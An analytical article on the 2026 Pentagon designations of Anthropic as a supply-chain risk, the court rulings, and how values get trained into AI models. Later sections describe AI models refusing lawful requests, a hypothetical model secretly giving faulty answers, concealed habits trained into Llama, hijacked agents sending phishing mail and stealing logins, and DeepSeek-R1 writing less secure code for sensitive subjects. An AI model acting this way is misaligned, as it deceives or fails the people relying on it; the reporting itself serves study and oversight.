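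A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X, accusing Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over the military's operational decisions. He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, announced the ban on commercial activity between Anthropic and anyone doing business with the military, and called the decision final. He still expected Anthropic to serve the Pentagon for up to six months.

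Civilian agencies acted on the President's post within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the AI service it runs for other agencies, the government's personnel office blocked Claude, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury followed on Monday. The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

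### Two designations and a removal order

The formal findings came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated Monday, March 2, one business day after Hegseth's post. On March 3 the Pentagon's acquisition chief and chief information officer recommended a designation under section 3252, with the memorandum attached, and Hegseth signed the designation. He made a separate determination under section 4713 the same day, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

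Anthropic received the section 3252 letter on March 4. The exclusion took effect immediately and had no end date, and the company had 30 days to appeal. The Pentagon showed Anthropic the supporting documents only after the company had sued. On the morning of March 4, Michael also emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here," but the two never reached an agreement.

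The Pentagon's chief information officer then told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts. Lin dates this order March 5, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report on the later appeal ruling, gives March 6. The deadline falls in the first days of September on either date.

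More than a hundred businesses quickly contacted Anthropic with questions about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. An injunction blocked most of the measures before anyone could test these forecasts.

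### What Michael's memorandum claimed

Michael wrote the risk assessment and was also the official negotiating with Anthropic. According to Lin, his four-page assessment contains the government's entire rationale for the section 3252 designation. The file also included a contractor's background report on Anthropic, dated February 26, but she found no evidence in it of the risks he described.

Michael argued that the danger had grown during the negotiations, from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to "an unacceptable national security threat". Claude had not changed in that time. He was judging Anthropic's conduct and what it suggested about how the company might behave later.

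**Interference.** Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. In a court declaration on March 17, he called this "reasonably likely". After Anthropic had given evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon is running it, Michael left the claim out of his next declaration, a week later. The government's lawyers now say the danger is that Anthropic could tamper with new versions before delivering them.

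Michael warned that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. Anthropic presented evidence that a deployed model does not change until someone replaces it, and the government did not rebut this. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before approving it, and the government did not explain in its file why those tests would miss such degradation.

On the risk of hidden biases or backdoors, Michael wrote that the Pentagon would have to run "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He had a point about the black box, since nobody can be sure what a model will do by reading its weights. But the government conceded before Lin that Claude is technically no riskier than any other such model. That left the claim that Anthropic was hostile, and the file described no technical means by which Anthropic would create or use a backdoor.

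**An operational veto.** Michael claimed that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said he was referring to a meeting on December 4, 2025, where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its prohibitions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the usage policy. Both accounts can be accurate, because Anthropic was offering to relax a prohibition case by case, but a commander who needed an exception would still have had to call a private company and wait for its answer.

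**Hostility in the press.** Michael complained that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon and was using good-faith negotiations for public relations. Amodei did speak publicly, as did Hegseth. The government later cited a leaked staff memo in which Amodei called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about their new deal "just straight up lies". The government's own index dates the article that published the memo to March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, so it cannot have been among his reasons.

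Michael's last charge was that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations, although the existing contract clearly permitted that use. In a later declaration, he traced this to a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software company supporting Pentagon operations. The file does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, thought the task wrong or illegal, or had some other worry. Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation. Neither side disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the February 27 posts, that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

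The judges who later ruled for the Pentagon took the episode more seriously. According to the D.C. Circuit majority, a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended". The majority also cited Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude, and occasions when those restrictions had stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

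A single remark of unknown content is very weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage an operation, especially when the chief executive disowned any objection. It is better evidence for the narrower worry that the two sides might disagree about what the contract allowed at a moment when the military had no time to argue about it.

### The two lawsuits

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because only the D.C. Circuit can review a section 4713 exclusion. Its case in the federal district court in San Francisco challenged the section 3252 designation and the February 27 posts.

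Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, blocking the designation and both directives while the case continued. She wrote that the measures appeared "designed to punish" Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* (Tillman, 2026). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another vendor by ordinary means. On April 2, the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. At the government's request, the Ninth Circuit put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

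On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. But they agreed to hear the case quickly, and held oral argument on May 19. From April, the Pentagon was therefore excluding Anthropic under section 4713 while an injunction stopped it from doing so under the other statute.

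Meanwhile, other officials were seeking Anthropic's help. On April 7 the company announced it would make its new Mythos model available for defensive cybersecurity work, and ten days later Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Lin cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos. The government gave her no evidence explaining why it would want help from a company it considered an intolerable risk.

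Anthropic could reply only after the section 4713 designation, and on June 3 the Pentagon refused to reconsider. Anthropic complained that the government should have told it sooner, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic then filed a second petition, challenging the refusal, and the court combined the two petitions. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) describes the second petition as a protective step.

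Lin gave final judgment in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on August 27, and Anthropic won on nearly everything. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded the terms of section 3252. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had overstepped his constitutional powers. She set aside the designation, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity and other agencies' actions to carry out the President's directive. She also issued a permanent injunction and refused to delay it even for a week.

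Four weeks later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk covered by that section, and rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The two courts applied different statutes, so the appeal ruling does not contradict Lin's reading of section 3252, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights.

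On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision, if left standing, would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse published his prediction that it would grant a rehearing. He based it on a small but relevant sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

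### What is banned now

As of late November 2026, the measures announced or signed between February 27 and March 6 stood as follows.

| Measure | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Section 4713 designation** | In force | The Pentagon can refuse contracts with Anthropic, and subcontracts that use Anthropic to do Pentagon work |
| **Order to remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems** | Enforceable, on the Congressional Research Service's reading of the September ruling | Pentagon components must remove Claude; the 180 days have run out |
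| **Section 3252 designation** | Set aside on August 27 | None |
| **Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic** | Set aside on August 27 | None; contractors may do other business with the company |
| **The President's directive to all agencies** | Lin barred the agencies that acted on it from enforcing it | Civilian agencies may buy Claude, or choose not to |

The ban in force covers only the Pentagon and the work that contractors do for it, but some contractors may stop using Claude altogether. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. A company with both military and civilian customers might find that easier than proving that it never used Claude for its Pentagon work.

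The government's appeal of the March injunction was still pending at the Ninth Circuit in October. A summary of the case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, revised that month, lists no appeal of the August judgment. Even if the full D.C. Circuit agrees to rehear the other case, that alone will not lift the section 4713 designation, which has been in force since March.

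## Must a supplier be hostile to count as a supply chain risk?

Neither statute requires the supplier to be hostile. The case against Kaspersky did not depend on its managers' intentions, but a hostile state stood behind the company, so nobody had to decide whether a supplier's own choices could be the danger. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic rested mainly on the company's own conduct, so the judges had to address that question.

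AI developers make the question harder because they deliberately shape how their products behave, and often say so. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic has blocked Claude from tasks such as making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a written constitution, which Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, described as a set of principles such as "balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance" and respecting privacy and political freedom.

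The two prohibitions the Pentagon objected to were in the usage policy, which Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

Anthropic therefore restricted its model through training and its customer through a contract. Whether either restriction amounts to a supply chain risk depends on a few words, which Judges Lin, Katsas and Henderson each interpreted differently.

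### Section 3252: an adversary who subverts

Lin held that Anthropic does not meet the definition in section 3252. She read the section as targeting covert acts by an adversary, not a company's public disagreement about contract terms.

The verbs support her view. An adversary might "sabotage" a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it, and each of these means working against the customer. A supplier that tells the Army in advance what its product may not be used for, and writes those limits into the contract, may be a nuisance, but it does not seem to have subverted anything.

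The word "adversary" helps her less than one might expect. In ordinary English, the other side in a lawsuit or a hard negotiation is an adversary. Congress wrote only "adversary", whereas the ICTS rules say "foreign adversary". The Pentagon's 2012 instructions counted terrorists among the threats, and terrorists can be American. So an American company can probably be an adversary if it is hostile enough. Emil Michael's risk memorandum called Anthropic "a hostile party", which is the label the Pentagon needed. But a supplier negotiating over two contract clauses doesn't seem to belong in the same category as spies and terrorists.

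The structure of section 3252 also favours a narrow reading. Officials can exclude a supplier without warning it, keep their reasons secret and block a bid protest. Congress is more likely to have accepted such weak legal protection for agents of a hostile power than for any American company that displeases the Pentagon.

The government had a better argument than the claim that public criticism is itself subversion. Open hostility might be a sign of covert acts to come, and because the definition covers a "risk", officials need not wait for such an act. Similarly, few people would let a contractor who despised them rewire their house. By the end of the case, after its concessions about the technology, the government was relying almost entirely on this argument. According to Lin, "trust" was the only remaining factor specific to Anthropic.

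The judge found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". That finding concerns the evidence as much as the meaning of the statute. The Pentagon might win under section 3252 against another American supplier if it had real evidence that the supplier planned sabotage, such as an internal message proposing it.

### Section 4713: what the supplier does, not why

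Judge Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, was interpreting broader language. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" could "manipulate" how a product is built or run and thereby "deny" its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a trade association for technology companies, reports that the majority defined "manipulate" as to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as to "decline to grant or allow".

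Under those meanings, Anthropic does what the definition describes. As a company, it is legally a person. Its training arranges and controls how Claude operates, and when Claude refuses a request, it declines to grant what the user asked for. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority accepted that the company acts "with noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

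The majority's reading made up for the weakest part of the Pentagon's case. Michael's memorandum gave no technical explanation of how Anthropic would sabotage a military system, but under that reading the Pentagon didn't need one, because the restrictions that Anthropic openly trains into Claude were enough.

There are good arguments for the majority's reading. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, though it could easily have put it before all of them. The contrast with section 3252, which uses "adversary" and "subvert," is even stronger evidence, because courts usually assume that Congress changes words for a reason.

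Motive is also hard to prove and often irrelevant. A commander whose software stops working during an operation has the same problem whether the supplier is helping an enemy or objects to war.

The dictionary meaning of "manipulate" covers nearly everything a manufacturer does, because designing a product means skilfully controlling how it functions. The full definition uses "manipulate" twice, once for what the person does to the product and once for the result. If both uses are neutral, any company that designs a working product creates a supply chain risk.

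The majority therefore relies on "deny" to limit the definition, but the meaning of that word is doubtful too. It appears between "surveil" and "disrupt". In computer security, to deny a system usually means to make it unavailable to its users, as in a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until nobody can reach it. A model that refuses one request in a thousand has denied something in the everyday sense, but it is still available to its users.

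The majority's broad reading doesn't require a bad motive or concealment, but "skillfully" still suggests that somebody acted deliberately. A model that refuses harmless requests because its training accidentally went wrong may well fall outside the definition.

CCIA also quotes the majority on the need for "more deference" to the Pentagon over "assessments of national security". Such deference makes sense when judging how much a failure would endanger troops, but much less when interpreting an English verb, because the Secretary of Defense has no special expertise in that.

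### The dissent: a word and its neighbours

Judge Henderson read the same list and came to the opposite conclusion. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), she decided the case on the statute alone and did not rule on the free speech claim.

Courts often take a general word at the end of a list of specific ones to mean more of the same kind. A café sign that bars "dogs, cats and other animals", for example, does not bar customers, although people are animals. Henderson applied this method to section 4713, where "manipulate" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that the word covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", but not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

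At the oral argument in May, she had already said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" on Anthropic's part, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The best textual support for her view is the word "maliciously". The majority's reading would give the limit Congress wrote no effect, because a supplier that introduced an unwanted function without malice would escape that item in the list but still be covered by "manipulate" a few words later.

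Her reading also has problems. The same list includes "extract data", which a product can do openly under a privacy policy, so not every term in the list implies sinister conduct. And if "manipulate" requires subversion, it means roughly what "subvert" means in section 3252, and it is hard to explain why Congress chose a different word.

The requirement of deceit causes the most trouble in practice. Suppose a supplier announced that it would shut down its software if the military entered a war the supplier disapproved of. The supplier would not be deceiving anyone, but any commander would want to remove the software. Henderson's formula seems not to cover this supplier. The Pentagon said it had a similar fear about Anthropic. After an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad, Michael wrote of "material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to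 stop working".

The word "unwanted" suggests a middle reading, in which manipulating a product could mean making it work against the terms on which the customer accepted it. A supplier that threatened a shutdown in breach of its contract or secretly weakened its product would then be a risk, but one that refused something the customer knew it would refuse when signing would not. In Anthropic's case, restrictions the Pentagon had known about and accepted would not count, but the company might be a risk if it seemed likely to deliver a new version of Claude with restrictions the Pentagon had never agreed to. This reading would let officials act on open threats without treating every known limitation as a security risk.

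### Why the majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling

The majority and Lin judged the same company on much the same memorandum, and Hegseth had signed both designations on the same day. Yet according to Bot Mutiny, the majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, whose definition it called narrower. The majority added that her decision could not control the review of section 4713, which Congress had assigned to the D.C. Circuit alone.

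Agreeing with Lin also helps the majority's argument. The difference in wording between the two statutes is among the best reasons for reading "manipulate" broadly, but it supports that reading only if "subvert" is narrow. If an open refusal could subvert a system, the difference would not show that "manipulate" is the broader term.

The courts applied different tests, which explains how one could find "ample support" for a designation where the other found almost none. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might commit sabotage, while the majority looked for evidence that Claude refuses some tasks because Anthropic trained it to, which nobody disputes.

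In *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) predicted on March 2 that Hegseth's announcement would not hold up legally. So far, they have been right about section 3252. But the rulings together leave that section's narrow definition with little practical effect, because an official who cannot show that an adversary is involved can use the same record to act under section 4713, which covers almost all information technology.

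One could defend this arrangement on the grounds that Congress attached more procedure to the wider definition it wrote in 2018, above all by giving the supplier 30 days to reply before an exclusion. If that procedure gives suppliers a fair hearing, the broader power may be no more dangerous than a narrow one that lacks such a hearing.

Hegseth excluded Anthropic before giving it that hearing. He invoked urgency, "in a single conclusory sentence" according to the company's rehearing petition. The majority held that any error was harmless because the Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused in June to change his mind. Lin, however, held that the procedural errors the Pentagon conceded under section 3252 were not harmless.

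The majority's approach makes it easy for officials to skip the supplier's 30 days to reply. An official who has publicly announced an exclusion is unlikely to reverse it after hearing from the supplier. If courts take the official's refusal to mean that an earlier reply would have made no difference, few suppliers will be able to prove that losing the 30 days harmed them.

### What Congress was worried about in 2018

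Anthropic argued from the start that Congress wrote the definition to guard against "[h]ostile nation states and other bad actors", in the words of a March court filing that CCIA quotes. Henderson also concluded from the legislative history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors". Frazier (2026) argues similarly in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words describe different threats.

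Judges disagree about how much legislative history should count. Frazier accepts that hearings, committee reports and floor statements do not settle what a statute means, and recalls that Justice Elena Kagan compared citing them to icing a cake that is already iced. But he notes that Supreme Court justices with different approaches to interpretation have recently looked beyond the text.

The narrow reading fits the circumstances in which Congress passed FASCSA. That year, Congress also acted against Huawei and ZTE, and its ban on Kaspersky took effect. The fear in those cases was that a hostile state would work secretly through a supplier. Neither case involved a company that openly refused a government request.

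A majority judge would reply that Congress often writes a law more broadly than the events that prompted it require, so that the law also covers the next threat. Congress named particular companies when it wanted to exclude them, but in section 4713 it wrote "any person", which is broader than it needed to deal with Russia and China.

But "any person" has a sensible explanation that does not involve open refusals. Officials who find tampered code may not know whether a foreign intelligence service, a criminal gang or an employee with a grudge was responsible, and the word "adversary" could force them to find out before they acted. "Any person" removes that obstacle by widening the range of people whose acts count, but it does not specify which acts count.

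The history is therefore weak evidence against reading "any person" broadly, and Anthropic does not need to use it that way. It is better evidence about "manipulate", where a court has to choose between two ordinary meanings, the skilled handling of a tool and underhand control. A Congress worried about secret tampering was more likely to mean the second.

The clause on foreign ownership gives the same view a little more support. Congress barred agencies from excluding a supplier solely because it is foreign-owned, so it evidently expected foreign suppliers to be the usual targets and wanted to protect the innocent ones. It would be strange for Congress to protect them but treat an American company's published safety training as a risk by definition.

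### "Virtually unchecked power"

In its petition to the full D.C. Circuit, Anthropic argues that the ruling confers "virtually unchecked power on the Secretary (and others) over all contractors", without requiring proof of hostility or a bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The reference to "others" matters because every agency head can use section 4713, and the interagency council's orders rest on the same definition. The court's reading arose from a dispute over autonomous weapons, but it would apply equally to software for processing farm subsidies.

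Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic before the panel, including briefs from retired senior officers, Catholic moral theologians, and OpenAI and Google employees writing in a personal capacity. The only brief for the government came from the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with the Trump administration. The numbers show how many groups feel exposed by the broad reading, but they don't show what Congress meant.

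The government's side can reasonably reply that "unchecked" is inaccurate, because meeting the definition is only the first step. The agency head must still make the two written findings, on necessity and on less intrusive measures, and defend them in court if the supplier sues. Many laws combine a broad trigger with conditions of this kind.

One argument that a supplier need not be hostile to be a risk concerns the military's needs. Joel Thayer, writing for AFPI, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks it cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The danger comes from depending on a product whose maker decides what it will do, and the maker's good intentions do not reduce that danger. A supplier with strong principles may even be more likely to act on them at a bad moment. Voters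 can remove the officials who decide how to fight a war, but not Anthropic's executives.

This is a strong argument for buying from another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do. It also explains why the Pentagon might want Claude out of its contractors' work, since declining to buy from Anthropic would not be enough to achieve that. But the argument supports the majority's definition only if the later conditions have some force, and the ruling weakened the most important of them.

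On less intrusive measures, the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for "a clean break" over the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining how each major contractor used Claude. Almost every milder measure takes time or money and has an uncertain result. If those drawbacks are enough to rule a measure out, an official will seldom have trouble finding that nothing milder was reasonably available.

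The usual way to correct a doubtful ruling is also unavailable, because only the D.C. Circuit hears challenges under section 4713. No other federal appeals court can read the statute differently and create a conflict that the Supreme Court might step in to settle. The majority's reading governs every agency in the country unless the full D.C. Circuit, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it.

"Virtually unchecked" is still an exaggeration. An official must give written reasons that a court will see, and the Constitution applies, although the majority rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. But the phrase is not much of an exaggeration for a supplier that openly restricts what its product will do.

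### A second vendor

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells a language model to the Army. Its executives never speak to the press. It has signed the "any lawful use" clause and has no objection to autonomous weapons or surveillance. It has trained its model to refuse to explain how to make nerve agents, and has disclosed this in its documentation. An Army laboratory that tests gas masks, and may lawfully synthesise nerve agents, asks the model how to make one, and the model refuses.

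On the majority's reading of section 4713, Larkfield is a "person" that skilfully arranged how the model operates by training it, and the model then declined to grant a lawful request. Larkfield therefore meets both parts of the definition, and the model would almost certainly refuse again if the laboratory repeated the request. The "any lawful use" clause in Larkfield's contract does not help, because it governs what the Army may do with the model and does not stop the model from refusing. In one respect Larkfield is in a worse position than Anthropic, because it agreed to all lawful uses and supplied a product that refuses one of them.

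Larkfield is safe from exclusion only while no agency wants to exclude it. An agency on good terms with the company would ask for a version without the refusal, much as Anthropic worked with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention when Claude refused some of its prompts. But an agency head who was angry about the price, or about something a director had said, would need only the two written findings to exclude Larkfield, because the definition is already met.

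The same is true of any developer that trains its model to refuse something a government user might lawfully ask for. It may also be true of older products, such as a drone whose maker has programmed it not to follow a pilot's command to fly near an airport. The definition no longer separates dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones, so the official has to tell them apart by judgement alone.

Henderson anticipated this. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. She described the choice that Anthropic's replacement would face: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

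Now suppose that Larkfield hides its restriction. Its model gives the laboratory a plausible but deliberately faulty recipe, and the company tells nobody. This is much more alarming than a refusal, because the laboratory may rely on the answer. Henderson's reading would now cover Larkfield, since it is deceiving its customer. The majority's reading already covered Larkfield, because its open refusal met the definition.

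The three readings would probably give the following results in a wider set of cases. Most are predictions, because courts have ruled only on Anthropic.

| Does the conduct meet the definition? | Section 3252, Lin | Section 4713, majority | Section 4713, dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A foreign intelligence service hides a backdoor in a model** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **A vendor secretly trains its model to give the military wrong answers** | Yes, if the vendor counts as an "adversary" | Yes | Yes |
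| **A vendor openly threatens to cut off the military during a war** | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |
| **A vendor openly trains its model to refuse some tasks** | No | Yes | No |
| **A training accident makes a model refuse harmless requests** | No | Doubtful | No |

The majority's reading also gives a vendor no legal credit for being open about what its model refuses to do. Larkfield's documentation lets the Army plan around the refusal, or choose another model before it signs. But the documentation is also a written admission that Larkfield controls what the model will not do, and an official could use it to support a designation. The D.C. Circuit used Anthropic's candour in this way when it began its first support for the Pentagon's finding with "As Anthropic admits".

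## Can excluding a supplier deal with the values trained into a model?

The D.C. Circuit judges could read about the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude because Anthropic had published them. Most embedded values are harder to learn about, since a developer may conceal some of them and many get into a model without anyone choosing them. Excluding a supplier removes everything in its model, but the agency then needs another model, which has its own values.

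### How a model gets its values

A model starts to acquire values in pretraining, when it picks up whatever assumptions are common in its training text. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in an order that language models can reflect "skewed or mistaken judgments embedded in their training data".

Developers add other values on purpose through fine-tuning. They collect conversations in which an assistant behaves as they want, and train the model to make similar replies more likely. They may also have people or another model compare pairs of answers, and train the model towards the preferred ones. The model generalises from these examples to situations they don't cover. This makes training useful, but it can also produce behaviour the developer didn't intend.

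Changing a model's values takes little data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a range of concealed habits into Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. In one version of the method, 3,000 conversations demonstrating a habit were enough, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones so that the model otherwise behaved normally.

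A buyer may face values that the developer publishes, values that it hides, or values that nobody intended. Congress wrote the exclusion powers with something like hidden values in mind. Secretly training a model to favour Russia would "maliciously introduce unwanted function", in the words of both statutes. A buyer can't negotiate over behaviour it doesn't know about, so removing the product is a sensible response.

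That reasoning is weaker for the other two kinds, published values and unintended values. A buyer can read about published values before signing a contract, then negotiate over them or choose another model. A developer will often want to fix unintended values once someone points them out.

### Refusals at the Centers for Disease Control

In 2025, commercial Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was not very surprising. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, and Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological weapons.

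Besides its training and usage policy, commercial Claude has external safeguards that monitor for harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Both the training and the safeguards can prevent an answer. A developer can adjust a safeguard for one customer, but removing a refusal trained into the weights may require a different model, because Anthropic cannot patch Claude like conventional software.

Anthropic dealt with the problem once it learned of it. In an email to the Pentagon during their contract talks, the company described the problem as "now almost resolved". Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought anyone had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution.

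The CDC discovered in the middle of its work that the model would not do part of the job, and it then depended on a private company to fix the problem. The CDC had time to wait, but a military unit might not. That risk justifies testing a model on an agency's own tasks before relying on it, and perhaps keeping a second model available. It is still a poor reason to exclude the supplier, since the CDC needed a different configuration of the same product and got one by asking.

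### What testers have found in Chinese models

Chinese models are the obvious ones to check for values that serve a hostile state. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic, using 19 benchmarks.

The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. But DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in only 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

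The security results were more dramatic. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf, by planting malicious instructions to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

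These defects are serious, but they don't slant the models towards Beijing, because criminals anywhere can exploit them. China's own testers had concerns too. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine medium risk. The weak safeguards look more like neglect than a plan to harm American users.

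A model's political slant depends heavily on the language of the question. In late 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Its answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores are not comparable with the earlier DeepSeek ones because CAISI had enlarged its set of questions. An intelligence analyst who works in Chinese would meet the slant often, while an office that drafts English memos might hardly notice it.

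Findings about a country's models also go out of date quickly. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on the model, which comes from the company formerly called Zhipu. It resisted custom-built attacks better than other open-weight models but less well than closed American ones. Its safeguards were still weak in places. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, and it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. Anyone who runs the weights can also remove the refusals.

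CAISI did not measure political slant in GLM-5.2. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) covers capability and cost, not slant. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a July 2026 study of Moonshot's next major model, concentrates on hacking. The best official figures on slant therefore describe models that their makers have since replaced. A former State Department official complains in Just Security that American testing of Chinese models has been "slow and sporadic", and recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release but the results languished inside the government.

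CAISI's impartiality is also open to question. It is part of the Commerce Department, which can ban Chinese technology under the ICTS rules, and the Commerce Secretary announced the DeepSeek results by declaring that "American AI dominates". The measurements may still be right, but an official who wanted to base an exclusion on them would do well to have someone else repeat them.

### Political words and insecure code

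Slant in an answer about Taiwan is easy to recognise. The security company CrowdStrike tested whether politics also changes how well a model does non-political work, which would be a stranger effect. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers ran the full DeepSeek-R1 model from its published weights so that no outside filter could affect the results.

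The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and paired each with 121 descriptions of whom the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model then scored the code for security flaws. When the researchers checked its scores against a person's on 85 answers, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

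CrowdStrike found vulnerable code in 19% of R1's answers when the prompts included no added detail. That was a respectable rate, since Lawfare reports 16% for a Western open model. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but by its own figures the increase is 43%.

Each combination received 250 prompts, so the Tibet result means about 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Among 121 combinations, one or two gaps of that size could arise by chance. Chance is less likely to explain the wider pattern, because CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code for several subjects sensitive in Beijing, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement.

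R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Its visible reasoning sometimes included a note that the group was sensitive, followed by a detailed plan for the code, but the final reply was only that it could not help. The researchers were running the bare weights, so the refusal had to come from training.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its R1 model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike's researchers suggest that training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things and, as a side effect, made its code worse. They did not test this explanation.

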